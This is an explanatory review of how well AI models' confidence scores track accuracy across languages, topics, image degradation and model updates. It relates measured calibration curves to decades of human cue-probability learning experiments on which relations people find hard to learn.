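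A separate correction for each language reduced the average ECE in the African languages from 43 to about 5 points but left AUROC unchanged. Grimbly also calculated what share of the African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its English error rate. The share was about 7.5% both before and after the correction.

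Newer models' calibration also varies by subject. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate their confidence in their finished answers. GPT-5.4's ECE was 19 points on trivia, 32 on mathematics and 29 on logic puzzles, while Claude's was 8, 11 and 47. Claude was much better calibrated than GPT-5.4 on trivia and mathematics, but much worse on logic puzzles.

Translating the questions into Marathi, a language of western India, changed calibration little. Calibration was much worse on 201 questions that native speakers had written about local events reported in Marathi news. For these two models, a question's topic affected calibration more than its language did.

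### Images unlike the training data

Image classifiers' confidence scores can also become less reliable when conditions change. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 classifiers on satellite and aerial photographs and found an average ECE below 4 points. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the photographs. With cloud at the third of five severity levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and 15 of the 16 classifiers had an ECE above 20 points. Nearly all of this calibration error was overconfidence. With motion blur at the same level, accuracy fell only to 66%, and 13 of the 16 had an ECE below 20 points.

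Classifiers' calibration on clear images hardly predicted their calibration under cloud (rank correlation 0.07). On two of the datasets, classifiers pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an ECE of 2.3 points on clear images and 44 points under cloud. For classifiers pretrained on ordinary photographs, ECE was 2.4 points on clear images and 25 points under cloud.

Other shifts can be as severe. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECEs above 55 points for classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches.

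An underconfident classifier, however, can become better calibrated as its accuracy falls towards its confidence. When Hekler and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of similar photographs, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the three newer, underconfident networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. But when they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin images, calibration got worse as image quality fell, as it usually does.

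As the brain-tumour classifiers showed, a temperature fitted on easier images can do harm on harder ones. *TrustMix* (2026) gives these ECEs for a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, in percentage points:

| | Ordinary photographs | Severely degraded photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| With temperature scaling | 3.4 | 10.1 |

The researchers had fitted the temperature on ordinary photographs, which improved calibration there but more than tripled the calibration error on degraded ones. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* compared 420 models on eight tasks and also found the reverse trade-off. Improving calibration on shifted images often made it worse on ordinary ones.

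### Changing tasks or models

A correction that a user learns on one task can fail on another, just as a fitted temperature can. Someone who practises on the easy task in the invented example learns that answers marked 95 are right 95% of the time. If they accept all 80 answers marked 95 on the hard task, they expect 4 errors and get 24. Someone who practises on the hard task learns that answers marked 85 are right 60% of the time. If they check the 80 answers marked 85 on the easy task, they expect to catch 32 errors and find 8.

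Automatic rules have the same weakness. Brom and Weigang used English requests to choose a confidence threshold for Jev, a commercial model, aiming for at least 95% of the decisions above it to be right. When they applied the threshold to 51 other combinations of language and region, it reliably met the target in only 8.

Users could learn a separate correction for each kind of question, but this takes more practice. If they check fifty answers spread evenly over five kinds, they see only ten of each. They also have to recognise which kinds need different corrections. Their own sense of difficulty may not help, because questions that are hard for people can be easy for a model, and vice versa.

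A model update can change the curve for one task and leave another almost unchanged. Michael and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. On HaluEval, where both versions rated the same supplied answers, 52% of them correct, mean confidence rose from 60% to 96%. On the science questions, confidence was 92% and accuracy 97% for both versions. A user who tested the new version only on science questions would have had no reason to suspect that its ratings of supplied answers had become far less reliable.

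## Which relations between a cue and an outcome do people find hardest to learn?

People learn a relation most easily when the outcome rises with the cue in a straight line. Curved and falling relations take longer, and relations that change direction are harder still. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in the 1960s and 1970s that did not involve AI. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) collects summaries of this research, compiled after a search that found 315 publications.

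### A typical experiment

In a typical experiment, the cue is a number such as 62 or a line of a certain length, and the participant predicts another number or line. Participants usually learn about the relation only by seeing the actual outcome after each prediction, and a session often has about 200 trials. In many experiments the relation is noisy, so a cue of 62 may be followed by 55 on one trial and 70 on another.

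Researchers usually measure success by the average size of the error or by achievement, which is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues (1997), in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, explain that counting correct answers wouldn't work because a prediction of 78 would count as wrong when the correct value is 79, even though it is almost perfect.

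### The order of difficulty

From the experiments with a single cue, Busemeyer and colleagues drew up a tentative order, starting with the hardest relations:

| Relation | Shape |
|---|---|
| Cyclic | Rises and falls at least twice, like a wave |
| Non-monotonic | Changes direction, like a U or a hump |
| Decreasing | Falls throughout |
| Increasing but curved | Rises throughout, but faster in some parts than in others |
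| Increasing and straight | Rises by the same amount for every step of the cue |

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this order than for others. Only one experiment, by Byun (1995), compared a cyclic relation with a quadratic one (a curve with a single change of direction), though the difference was large. Most comparisons of rising and falling relations used straight lines, so it is less certain that a straight falling line is harder to learn than every curved rising one.

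People also learn smooth relations faster than jagged ones. Carroll (1963) had participants learn which position on a line went with each of 15 positions in a slot. For some groups the pairs followed a straight line or a quadratic curve, and for others Carroll paired the same positions at random. The average error was 0.58 for the quadratic curve and 1.29 for its random counterpart. According to Holzworth, responses varied smoothly with the cue even when the pairs were random, so people may learn a smoothed version of a jagged relation.

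Whether a relation is straight depends on the scale. Koh and Meyer (1991) trained people to turn the duration of a tone into a movement of a certain size, and straight relations were easiest to learn only when both duration and size were measured on a logarithmic scale. An AI's calibration curve can also be straight on one scale and bent on another. If a temperature of 2 would correct the AI's overconfidence on two-option questions, its curve is straight in log-odds but bent in percentages. Accuracy rises by 13 points as confidence goes from 50% to 75%, and by nearly 10 points as it goes from 95% to 99%, so a learner who thinks in percentages has to learn a curved relation.

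Curved relations differ in difficulty too. Byun compared five relations in which the outcome always rises with the cue. Participants made the smallest errors on the straight line, the largest on an S-shaped curve and the second largest on a logarithmic curve. They predicted too low where a curve bulged upward and too high where it sagged, so their predictions were closer to a straight line than the true values were.

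### Falling relations

Naylor and Clark (1968) tested the effect of direction with nine groups of ten undergraduates, who each completed 200 trials. The correlation between cue and outcome ranged across groups from −0.80 to +0.80 in steps of 0.20. According to Holzworth's summary, participants with a positive correlation followed the cue too closely, meaning that their predictions correlated with it more strongly than the outcomes did. This excess grew as the true correlation got weaker. Participants with a negative correlation followed the cue too loosely. Naylor and Clark attributed the difference to a general expectation that related things rise together.

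In three experiments with 96 high school students, Brehmer (1973) found that students learned positive relations faster than negative ones, but their final performance depended only on the size of the correlation, not on its sign. *Ingredients of intuitive regression* describes an experiment with high and moderate correlations of both signs, and confirms that different factors determine the speed of learning and the final performance.

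Schmitt and Dudycha (1975), in *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*, found much poorer learning from negative cues. Eighty psychology students, ten in each of eight conditions, predicted a number from two other numbers over 150 trials. The two cues correlated +0.60 and +0.20 with the outcome in half the conditions, and −0.60 and −0.20 in the other half. Students with negative cues showed little or no learning, and their achievement was lower than the other students' in every block of 25 trials.

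Rolison (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, describes more encouraging results from later experiments by Evans and colleagues. Participants predicted better than chance from negative cues after only 80 trials, even with up to 25% noise in the feedback, but they still did worse than with positive cues.

### Why the results on falling relations disagree

One reason is that Schmitt and Dudycha's task was harder. Brehmer's students had a single cue, while theirs had two that were correlated with each other, in some conditions as strongly as 0.89. In those conditions the best prediction gave the two cues weights of opposite sign. This complication can explain why 150 trials were not enough for the negative tasks, but not why negative cues were harder to learn than positive ones, because the students with positive cues faced it too.

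Noise may add to the difficulty, but accounts of its effect conflict. Rolison cites Brehmer's experiments as evidence that noise and weak correlations make negative relations harder to learn, but not positive ones. Holzworth, summarizing the same experiments, reports that students learned faster when tasks had more unexplained variation.

Rising relations are probably also easier to learn because the outcome is often close to the cue. Suppose both run from 0 to 100, and someone always repeats the cue as their prediction. If the outcome equals the cue, they are right without having learned anything, but if it is 100 minus the cue, they are off by 80 when the cue is 90. In an experiment with 83 undergraduates, Slovic (1974) varied how close the outcome was to the cue separately from the direction of the relation, and found that closeness was the major influence on learning.

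Two experiments with children fit this explanation. Björkman (1965) had twelve-year-olds learn pairs of line lengths, and they did significantly better with a rising relation, even on lengths they had not practised. When Eisler and Spolander (1970) chose rising and falling relations with the same total squared difference between cues and outcomes, sixth graders performed about equally well on both. But each group had only seven children, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

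In a second experiment, with 54 undergraduates, Slovic found that a falling relation was much easier to learn without the middle values of the cue. On a scale from 0 to 100, a cue of 50 goes with an outcome of about 50 whether the relation rises or falls. Such trials seem to confirm the rising rule that most people start with, so learners who see many of them have less reason to give it up.

### Labels that suggest the wrong direction

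The names of the cue and the outcome also create expectations. Someone predicting the quality of goods from their price, for example, will expect quality to rise with price. Busemeyer and colleagues conclude that people learn best when the names suggest the true direction of the relation and worst when they suggest the opposite, although people gradually adjust even then.

Suitable labels can make a negative relation about as easy to learn as a positive one. In experiments by Muchinsky and Dudycha (1975), 160 undergraduates predicted a score from two cues. For some, the cues were labelled as a loan applicant's average monthly debt and number of creditors, and the outcome as a credit score. Others saw only "Cue 1", "Cue 2" and "criterion". People with the abstract labels did better when the correlations were positive than when they were negative, while those with the loan labels did about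 equally well either way, presumably because they expected more debt to mean a lower score.

Misleading labels can make people's predictions less accurate even when they know the correlations. Miller (1971) asked 444 people to predict students' examination results from three cues and told them how strongly each cue correlated with the results (+0.48, −0.32 and +0.18). Some participants saw false labels. Predictions were less accurate when the labels conflicted with the correlations than when they fitted them, except among the 49 statisticians in the study.

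"Confidence" is itself a label, and it suggests that accuracy rises with the score.

### Relations that change direction

De Klerk and Oppe (1972) compared a straight relation with a quadratic one in 16 people, at two levels of noise. The quadratic relation was harder to learn, and more noise made learning harder still. People learning the quadratic relation improved the straight-line part of their predictions first and the curved part only later. The straight-line part is the line that best fits the curve, so these participants were looking for that line first.

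How much of a curve rises also matters. De Klerk and Vroon (1974) trained three groups of eight people, each on a different curve. A J-shaped curve, which falls briefly and then rises a long way, was easiest to learn. Its mirror image, which falls a long way and then rises briefly, was harder, and a symmetrical U was hardest. According to Holzworth's summary, all groups gradually improved with practice. A rising straight line roughly fits a J, but no straight line helps with a symmetrical U because it has no overall direction.

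Practice can overcome the preference for linear relations, at least when the true relation does not change direction. Summers, Summers and Karkau (1969) showed 64 undergraduates slides of simulated blood cells and asked them to predict each cell's age from two of its features. The relation was linear, multiplicative or exponential, depending on the group. Students tended to use a linear rule at first, but over 640 trials, more than three times the usual number, their predictions generally came to match the relation they had seen. These results are group averages, so some students may not have learned the relation.

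### Testing rules or storing examples

Brehmer (1974) explained the order of difficulty by proposing that people test rules in sequence. They first try a rule in which the outcome rises in a straight line with the cue. If the feedback contradicts it, they try a falling straight line, then a hump, and finally a U. On this account, relations whose rules are tried later take longer to learn.

Five experiments with 140 students supported this account. In the first three, Brehmer measured how readily students thought of each rule, and the straight rising rule came first. In the fourth, the speed of learning followed the same order. In the fifth, students reported which rules they were testing, and they tested them in the predicted order.

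In a later study of Brehmer's, twenty undergraduates learned J-shaped relations, which fits the account less well because the original list had no such rule. Brehmer (1975) suggested that the list might be longer than the earlier studies had revealed, or that people construct new rules when they need them. Either change makes the account harder to refute, because almost any relation that people learn can then count as a rule they tested.

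Busemeyer and colleagues also object that Brehmer never specified how a learner decides to reject a rule or chooses a rule's slope and height. They add that mathematical versions of the account poorly predict people's responses outside the range of the training examples. After training on a rising curve that gradually flattens, these versions can predict a fall at higher cue values, where people continue to predict a rise.

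They propose instead that people store associations between particular cues and outcomes. Their model is a small neural network with one row of units for possible cue values and another for possible outcomes. Every cue unit has a connection to every outcome unit. A cue activates the unit for its own value most strongly and the units for similar values less. After feedback, the model changes the weight w of each connection by

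change in w_ij = α × a_i × (c_j − o_j)

Here a_i is the activation of cue unit i, o_j is the model's activation of outcome unit j, and c_j is the activation that the correct outcome produces in that unit. The learning rate α was 0.07 in the simulations. The connections from the active cue units to an outcome unit get stronger if the model activates that outcome too weakly, and weaker if it activates it too strongly.

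In the model, a cue of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 fully activates the unit for 40, and activates the units for 45 and 50 at 37% and 2% of that strength. Feedback about one cue therefore also changes predictions for similar cues, which is why the model learns smooth relations faster than jagged ones. When the researchers made the spread of activation much narrower, the model no longer learned smooth relations faster.

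The network learns each part of the scale separately, so it can represent a hump, which the straight line that Li and Steyvers use to model a user's beliefs cannot.

If the network's weights start at random, it learns falling lines as fast as rising ones, whereas people learn falling lines more slowly. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore set the starting weights so that the network first predicts an outcome equal to the cue. It then reproduced the slower learning of falling relations and the order of difficulty from straight to quadratic to cyclic. In both accounts, people start out expecting a rising line. The accounts differ over whether people then replace one rule with another or adjust many separate associations.

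People learn quadratic and cyclic relations better when the cue values come in increasing order than when they come at random. The network, which tests no rules, also did better with an orderly sequence, and its average error on a quadratic relation fell from 0.044 to 0.031. Researchers had assumed that order helps people by making rules easier to test, but this result suggests it could help without any rule testing.

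People predict outcomes almost as accurately for new cue values within the range they practised as for the practised values themselves. Beyond that range, their predictions continue in the right direction but are less accurate. The network alone fails there because its predictions drift back to their starting value. Busemeyer and colleagues solved this by combining the network's stored associations with a rule that extends a straight line through the nearest practised values. If people extrapolate in the same way, a user who has seen only scores of 80% and above will guess what 60% means by continuing the line downward.

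Rolison ran eight experiments to look for signs of deliberate reasoning. Participants typically saw four cues, two of them irrelevant, and completed 80 trials with feedback, then 40 without. On tasks with negative cues, people with a larger working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a short time) performed better. Rolison concluded that people learn negative cues partly by deliberate reasoning but positive ones without it. An extra memory task during the final 40 trials didn't disrupt performance, so applying what they had learned seems to have taken less effort than learning it.

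Evans and colleagues had come to a different conclusion. On their harder tasks, participants predicted better than chance but had a very poor idea of how the cues related to the outcome. Neither account seems sufficient alone, and how much each explains probably varies with the task.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

A learner can know a relation and still predict badly. Deane, Hammond and Summers (1972) proposed that two separate problems explain the poor results on complex curved relations: people have trouble acquiring the rule, and they have trouble applying it. Their two experiments with 100 undergraduates supported the distinction. Schmitt and Dudycha use a formula that separates the two and holds when the remaining variation in the outcome is random:

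achievement = predictability × matching × consistency

Predictability is the highest correlation with the outcome that anyone could reach. Matching measures how well the learner's rule agrees with the best one, and consistency measures how closely the learner follows their own rule from trial to trial. If predictability is 0.9, a learner who knows the best rule perfectly but applies it with a consistency of 0.7 has an achievement of 0.63, as does a learner with perfect consistency and a matching score of 0.7.

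Schmitt and Dudycha saw such a pattern among their students with positive cues. When the two cues were positively correlated with each other, the students were consistent, but their weights matched poorly. When the cues were negatively correlated, the weights matched better, but the students were less consistent. Achievement did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Studies disagree on whether people struggle with curved relations mainly because they don't learn them or because they can't reliably apply what they know. Hammond and Summers (1972) reviewed several kinds of judgement research and concluded that people often have the necessary knowledge but can't apply it reliably. Brehmer (1971) supported this conclusion with a study in which people assigned numbers to lines according to four kinds of rule. They were most skilled with the straight rising rule, less with the straight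 falling one, and least with the U and the hump. Sheets and Miller (1974), however, attributed poor results on U-shaped and hump-shaped relations to a lack of knowledge. Their 80 students were worse at detecting the curved pattern than a straight one. Holzworth's summaries of these studies don't show which problem matters more, and both could easily affect the same learner.

### Noise and rare cues

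Uhl (1966) tested the effect of noise by having participants predict a number from three cues over 360 trials. The cues together explained 100%, 67%, 33% or 0% of the variation in the outcome, depending on the group. Performance fell linearly as this share decreased, and Uhl concluded that learning suffers seriously whenever the cues don't fully determine the outcome.

Confidence scores are a very noisy cue by this standard. For the first invented assistant, the confidence score has a correlation of 0.20 with whether the answer is right, equal to the weakest positive correlation Naylor and Clark tested. The score explains only 4% of the variation in outcomes. Much of this noise is unavoidable, because an answer with an 85% chance of being right still turns out right or wrong.

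Noise can also change which way of thinking works best. Earle (1973) gave people 90 trials with a hump-shaped relation. Earle told one group to rely on quick impressions and the other to reason slowly, with pencil and paper. The slow reasoners did better when the cue completely determined the outcome, but the impression group did better when a little noise reduced the correlation to 0.95. Slow reasoners may read meaning into chance deviations, although Holzworth's summary doesn't establish this.

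People also find it hard to learn how well a rare cue predicts an outcome. In an experiment by Bauer (1972), 144 undergraduates learned to predict events from two cues, one of which could be more frequent than the other. They underestimated how well the rarer cue predicted the event and overestimated how well the more frequent one did. When they could bet on the outcome of either cue, they tended to choose the more frequent one regardless of how well it predicted. Similarly, a user might undervalue an assistant's rare low scores, even if they are a good sign of an error.

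### Relations that change during learning

People take longer to learn a changed relation than the original one. Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) gave 29 nurses 200 trials with three cues. For the first 100 trials, the cues had weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the nurses weighted them in the right order within 20 trials. The researchers then reversed the weights and changed nothing else. The nurses did not get the new order right until the third block of 20 trials, so having learned the old order at least doubled the practice they needed.

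Changes in the strength of a relation cause similar errors. 180 undergraduates learned to predict an outcome from a single cue whose correlation with it either fell from 0.895 to 0.634 or rose from 0.634 to 0.895 (Dudycha, Dumoff and Dudycha, 1973). Before the change, their predictions followed the cue about as closely as the outcomes did. Afterwards, their predictions followed the cue too closely if the correlation had fallen and not closely enough if it had risen. The number of trials before the change made no systematic difference.

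Brehmer and Lindberg (1972) found that students responded more quickly to an increase in noise than to a decrease. If this holds for AI confidence, users will notice sooner when an assistant's scores become less informative than when they become more informative.

Learning two relations at once also causes interference. Brehmer (1973) had 96 students learn pairs of single-cue tasks side by side. They learned to respond differently to the two tasks, but the difference was smaller than when students learned the tasks one at a time. The weaker cue interfered more with learning the stronger cue than the stronger cue did with learning the weaker one. A user who tries to learn one correction for mathematics and another for trivia may therefore end up with two corrections that are too similar.

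## Which real AI calibration curves fall into the hard categories?

Most measured AI calibration curves rise, which puts them among the easier relations to learn, but many bend and some hardly rise at all. Falling curves are rare, and the most dramatic report of one came from a scoring error. The evidence for curves that change direction is even weaker, because it comes from bins that probably hold only a few answers.

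### Rising curves on one side of the diagonal

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, plotted accuracy against confidence for the image classifier EVA-02 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They grouped the answers into 15 bins of equal size. In both models, accuracy rose fairly steadily with confidence, even before any correction.

EVA-02's ECE on ImageNet was 26.2 points. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, and a leading ImageNet classifier gets far less than 26% of images wrong, so most of EVA-02's curve must lie above the diagonal.

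Stated confidence usually rises with accuracy too. Michael and colleagues describe a strong positive relation in the calibration plots for their six question sets. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.96 for a DeepSeek model and 0.94 for a Claude Sonnet model. The test had only 99 trivia questions, and DeepSeek's figure depends on the nine it got wrong.

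Results were more modest in a larger comparison of 33 language models, which each answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, found AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.70. A typical curve therefore rises, but wrong answers often get high scores too. Because AUROC summarises the whole range of scores, a value of 0.70 doesn't rule out a dip somewhere along the curve.

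A user can correct a rising curve with one addition or subtraction only if the gap is the same at every score. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) provides a good test, because the Laya model was underconfident in every bin that contained answers. Its mean confidence was 55.3% and its accuracy was 76.7%. The ECE was 21.4 points with 10, 15 or 20 bins, because the ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy when all the gaps have the same sign.

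But the gaps in Laya's bins ranged from 6.5 to 27.5 points. A user who added 21 points to every score would still be about 15 points too high in one bin and 6 points too low in another. The addition would help on average, but it would push high scores above 100%, turning 85% into 106%.

Subtraction has the same problem at the low end of the scale. Zhao and colleagues measured an ECE of 64.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about little-known facts. Subtracting 65 points from any score below 65% would give a negative number.

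A straight line steeper or flatter than the diagonal also has uneven gaps between confidence and accuracy, so uneven gaps don't prove that a curve bends. People in the cue-learning experiments learned straight rising lines most easily, whatever the slope. The pooled curve from Sánchez's audit of six models on financial documents seems to bend. Accuracy rises by about 1.1 points per point of confidence between the two lowest confidence bands, and by about 1.9 between the two highest. A user who learned to subtract 11 points, the gap for scores in the 90s, would expect 60% accuracy in the band where scores average 71%, but only 41% of those answers were right.

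### What a bent curve requires of a user

Suppose a model answers questions with two options, and its log-odds are twice as large as they should be. The true odds are then the square root of the reported odds. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the true odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Other scores work out as follows:

| Reported confidence | True accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 5 points |
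| 80% | 67% | 13 points |
| 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 95% | 81% | 14 points |
| 99% | 91% | 8 points |

The whole curve bends below a straight line and gets steeper towards the top, so it belongs to the rising but curved relations. But between 80% and 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy stays between 13 and 15 points. A user who sees only that range could subtract 14 points and never be off by much more than one point. The same rule would turn 60% into 46%, 9 points too low, and 99% into 85%, 6 points too low.

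Someone who sees the whole range may try to fit a straight line to it, as people in the experiments tended to do. On a line through the true rates at scores of 50% and 99%, a score of 80% corresponds to a rate of about 75%, but the true rate is 67%. The user would then trust the model too much in the middle of the scale.

Underconfidence of the same kind bends the curve the other way. If the log-odds are half as large as they should be, the true odds are the square of the reported ones. A score of 75% then means 90%, 80% means 94%, and 90% means 99%. The gap is 15 points at 75%, 14 at 80%, and 9 at 90%.

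Real classifiers have errors of roughly this shape. Hao and colleagues fitted a single temperature to EVA-02, which cut its ECE from 26.2 to 3.0 points on held-out ImageNet images. The two-option formula is only an approximation there because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The match was poorer for the Llama model. Hao and colleagues fitted a slope and an intercept to its raw output values, but its ECE on MMLU fell only from 18.3 to 9.0 points.

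The formula fits stated confidence poorly at 100%. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so halving them still gives 100%. But language models are often wrong when they state 100%, so a user has to learn the accuracy of that score separately.

A bend may matter less to these users than it did to people in the experiments, who had to predict a number on every trial, because many users only need to decide whether to check an answer. For example, a user might want to check every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. On the curve in the table, answers reported at 94% are right 80% of the time, so the user can check every answer scored below 94% and ignore the rest of the curve. A single cutoff works for any curve that always rises. If accuracy falls anywhere as reported confidence rises, the user may need two or three cutoffs.

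### Curves that are almost flat

A flat curve can't be ranked by difficulty, because its scores have no relation to accuracy for users to learn. The seven small models in Cacioli's trivia study had nearly flat curves. Gemma 3 1B was a more extreme case, with a score of exactly 100 on 96% of the MMLU questions and an AUROC of 0.50. Qwen1.5-7B, an older model, used at most six different scores on any of ten benchmarks, and its average AUROC was also 0.50.

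A user can learn only such a model's average accuracy, which takes no understanding of the scores. The average is of little use when conditions change. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL's mean stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% across 19 kinds of image degradation. The model was right on 22% of the images in severe low light, but almost always right on some compressed images. A user who had learned its accuracy on the compressed images would greatly overestimate it in severe low light.

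Qwen2-VL's internal confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99. The flat curve therefore reflects how the model states its confidence, and a different score from the same model could give users a pattern to learn.

### Reports of falling curves

The lowest AUROC on record for a current model comes from *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), which Cacioli has since corrected. After each answer, 20 models decided whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was right. Together, the two decisions give a four-level confidence scale. The three models that Cacioli's screen had marked as invalid had a mean AUROC of 0.357, compared with 0.624 for the 14 that passed.

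An AUROC of 0.357 means that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Nearly all of this effect came from DeepSeek-R1, which had an AUROC of 0.031. The other two models were close to chance, at 0.522 and 0.518.

In November 2026, Cacioli published a correction that removes the reversal. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions. The software recorded each refusal as an answer that the model kept and bet on, then scored it as wrong, which added dozens of confident errors that the model had not made.

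On the other 452 questions, which had two options each, DeepSeek-R1 made only six errors. It withdrew all six, but it also withdrew 95% of its correct answers, keeping only 24. It was extremely cautious, but its decisions give no sign of a reversal. None of the 20 models was reliably more likely to keep a wrong answer than a correct one.

DeepSeek-R1 bet on five of its six errors and on only 39% of its right answers, but six errors are too few to establish a pattern. When the same model stated its confidence from 0 to 100 on two samples of MMLU questions, its AUROCs were good, at 0.77 and 0.81.

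Cacioli also reanalysed another group's released answers from 11 older models on ten benchmarks, with about 1,000 answers for each of the 110 combinations. The AUROCs averaged 0.61, and the lowest was 0.43. If only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an uninformative score gets an AUROC of 0.43 or below about once in 20 tries, so one such value among 110 would not be surprising. If 400 are wrong, chance almost never produces a value that low. The 0.43 could therefore be a real reversal if it came from a hard benchmark, but chance could explain it if it came from an easy one.

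*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* offers more direct evidence. The models had to match three short essays on happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Common stereotypes led to wrong answers because the seventeen-year-old had written the most formal essay and the 45-year-old had written casually about ice hockey. The correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.27 for GPT-4o, −0.21 for Grok 4.5 and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

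These correlations are small in practical terms. Given how much each model's scores varied, GPT-4o was about 5 points more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The difference was 3 to 4 points for Grok and about 2 for Gemini. A user who checked only low-confidence answers would have caught slightly fewer errors than one who checked the same number at random.

The correlations also rest on only three texts, which each model saw many times. A negative correlation may mostly reflect that a model was most confident about the text it most often misplaced. The significance tests treat the three answers in a session as independent, although misplacing one text forces at least one other error. Still, the result suggests that a real falling curve might occur when a set of questions is full of misleading clues, because the strongest clues could produce both the highest confidence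 and the most errors.

Accuracy and confidence can also move in opposite directions from one kind of question to another. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares questions with one, two, four and six valid answers. As the number of valid answers grew, models of all families and sizes were right more often, but their confidence fell.

Confidence scores based on probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers can be low when a question has several correct answers. A model asked for a prime number below 20 might spread its replies evenly over all eight, so each reply would be correct but have a probability of only 12.5%. A user who gets a mixture of such questions and questions with one valid answer could see accuracy fall as confidence rises, even if accuracy rises with confidence within each type. Pooling a hard and an easy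 task can reverse a curve in the same way.

A system can also produce a decreasing relation by reporting uncertainty instead of confidence. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) tested language models on Brazilian university entrance exams and had them rate their uncertainty. More than 90% of answers were right at the two lowest levels, and accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose. This relation should be easier to learn than most decreasing ones, because the word "uncertainty" already suggests the right direction, as the loan labels did in the cue-learning experiments.

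### Dips that may be due to chance

Some of the largest known gaps between confidence and accuracy in a single bin come from a benchmark of formal proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) asked language models to fill in missing steps in 200 proofs and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. It converted these ratings to 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an ECE of 12 points, but the gap in their worst bins was 50 points for GPT-5.2 and 75 points for Gemini.

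Both models did much better at the highest level, with gaps of 0.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 12 points for Gemini. Gemini's answers there must have been right about 83% of the time, since accuracy 12 points above 95% would exceed 100%. The gap in Gemini's worst bin would be exactly 75 points if that bin was at level 4 and every answer in it was wrong, which would give the curve a deep dip just before the top. The gap would be the same if the bin was at level 2 and every answer in it was right, but the curve would then have a peak near the bottom.

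Either result would make the curve change direction. But bins in which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, usually contain few answers. Gemini's worst bin held at most about 33 of the 200 answers, because a larger bin would have made the ECE higher than it was. If most of Gemini's answers were at level 5, that level alone accounts for most of the ECE, so the worst bin can have held only a few answers.

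A calibration curve can easily show a false dip when a bin holds few answers. Suppose an assistant gets 14 of 20 answers right when its stated confidence is in the 70s, and 6 of 10 right when it is in the 80s. Its curve drops from 70% to 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for the 80s bin runs from 31% to 83%. The true accuracy in that bin could well be 80%, in which case the true curve would rise.

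False dips of this kind are common in small bins. If two neighbouring bins have true accuracies of 60% and 70%, and each holds ten answers, the bin with the higher true accuracy will have the lower measured accuracy about 24% of the time. With 100 answers in each, this still happens about 6% of the time. So even when the true relation rises smoothly, a curve with many small bins will often zigzag and could look cyclic.

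Bin edges can add to the problem, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also reports smoothed curves, which average over neighbouring scores and don't jump at the edges. Smoothing makes a curve easier to read but can't make up for missing answers.

Bins can hide irregularities as well as create them. If answers given 86% and 88% confidence had very different accuracies, a single bin covering 80–89% would not show the difference. People learn jagged relations slowly, but researchers would need many answers at each exact confidence score to detect one.

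### How well the curves match the categories

| Curve | Where it was measured | Category | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, above the diagonal | Image classifier EVA-02, in tests by Hao and colleagues | Increasing but curved | Strong |
| Rising, above the diagonal, with uneven gaps | *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* | Increasing, either straight or curved | Strong for the direction only |
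| Rising, below the diagonal | Six language models in Sánchez's audit | Increasing but curved | Strong for the direction, moderate for the bend |
| Almost flat | Gemma 3 1B and Qwen1.5-7B, in tests reported by Cacioli | None, because there is no relation to learn | Strong |
| Accuracy falls as stated uncertainty rises | *Alvorada-Bench* | Decreasing, with a helpful label | Strong |
| Accuracy rises as confidence falls, across kinds of question | *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* | Decreasing, if a user gets a mixture | Moderate |
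| Accuracy falls as stated confidence rises | *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* | Decreasing | Weak, with three misleading texts |
| Very large gap at one confidence level | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in tests by Arkoudas and Batzoglou | Possibly non-monotonic | Very weak, probably with few answers |
| Wave | No known case | Cyclic | No evidence |

### Where the comparison is weak

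The order of difficulty comes from experiments in which people predicted a quantity and could see from each outcome roughly where the curve lay. An AI system's answer is usually just right or wrong, and a user learns much less from a single right answer because it is nearly as likely at a true accuracy of 85% as at 95%. Busemeyer and colleagues note that people can learn a simple straight-line relation in far fewer than 100 trials, but they were writing about predicting quantities, so the figure may be too optimistic for right-or-wrong feedback.

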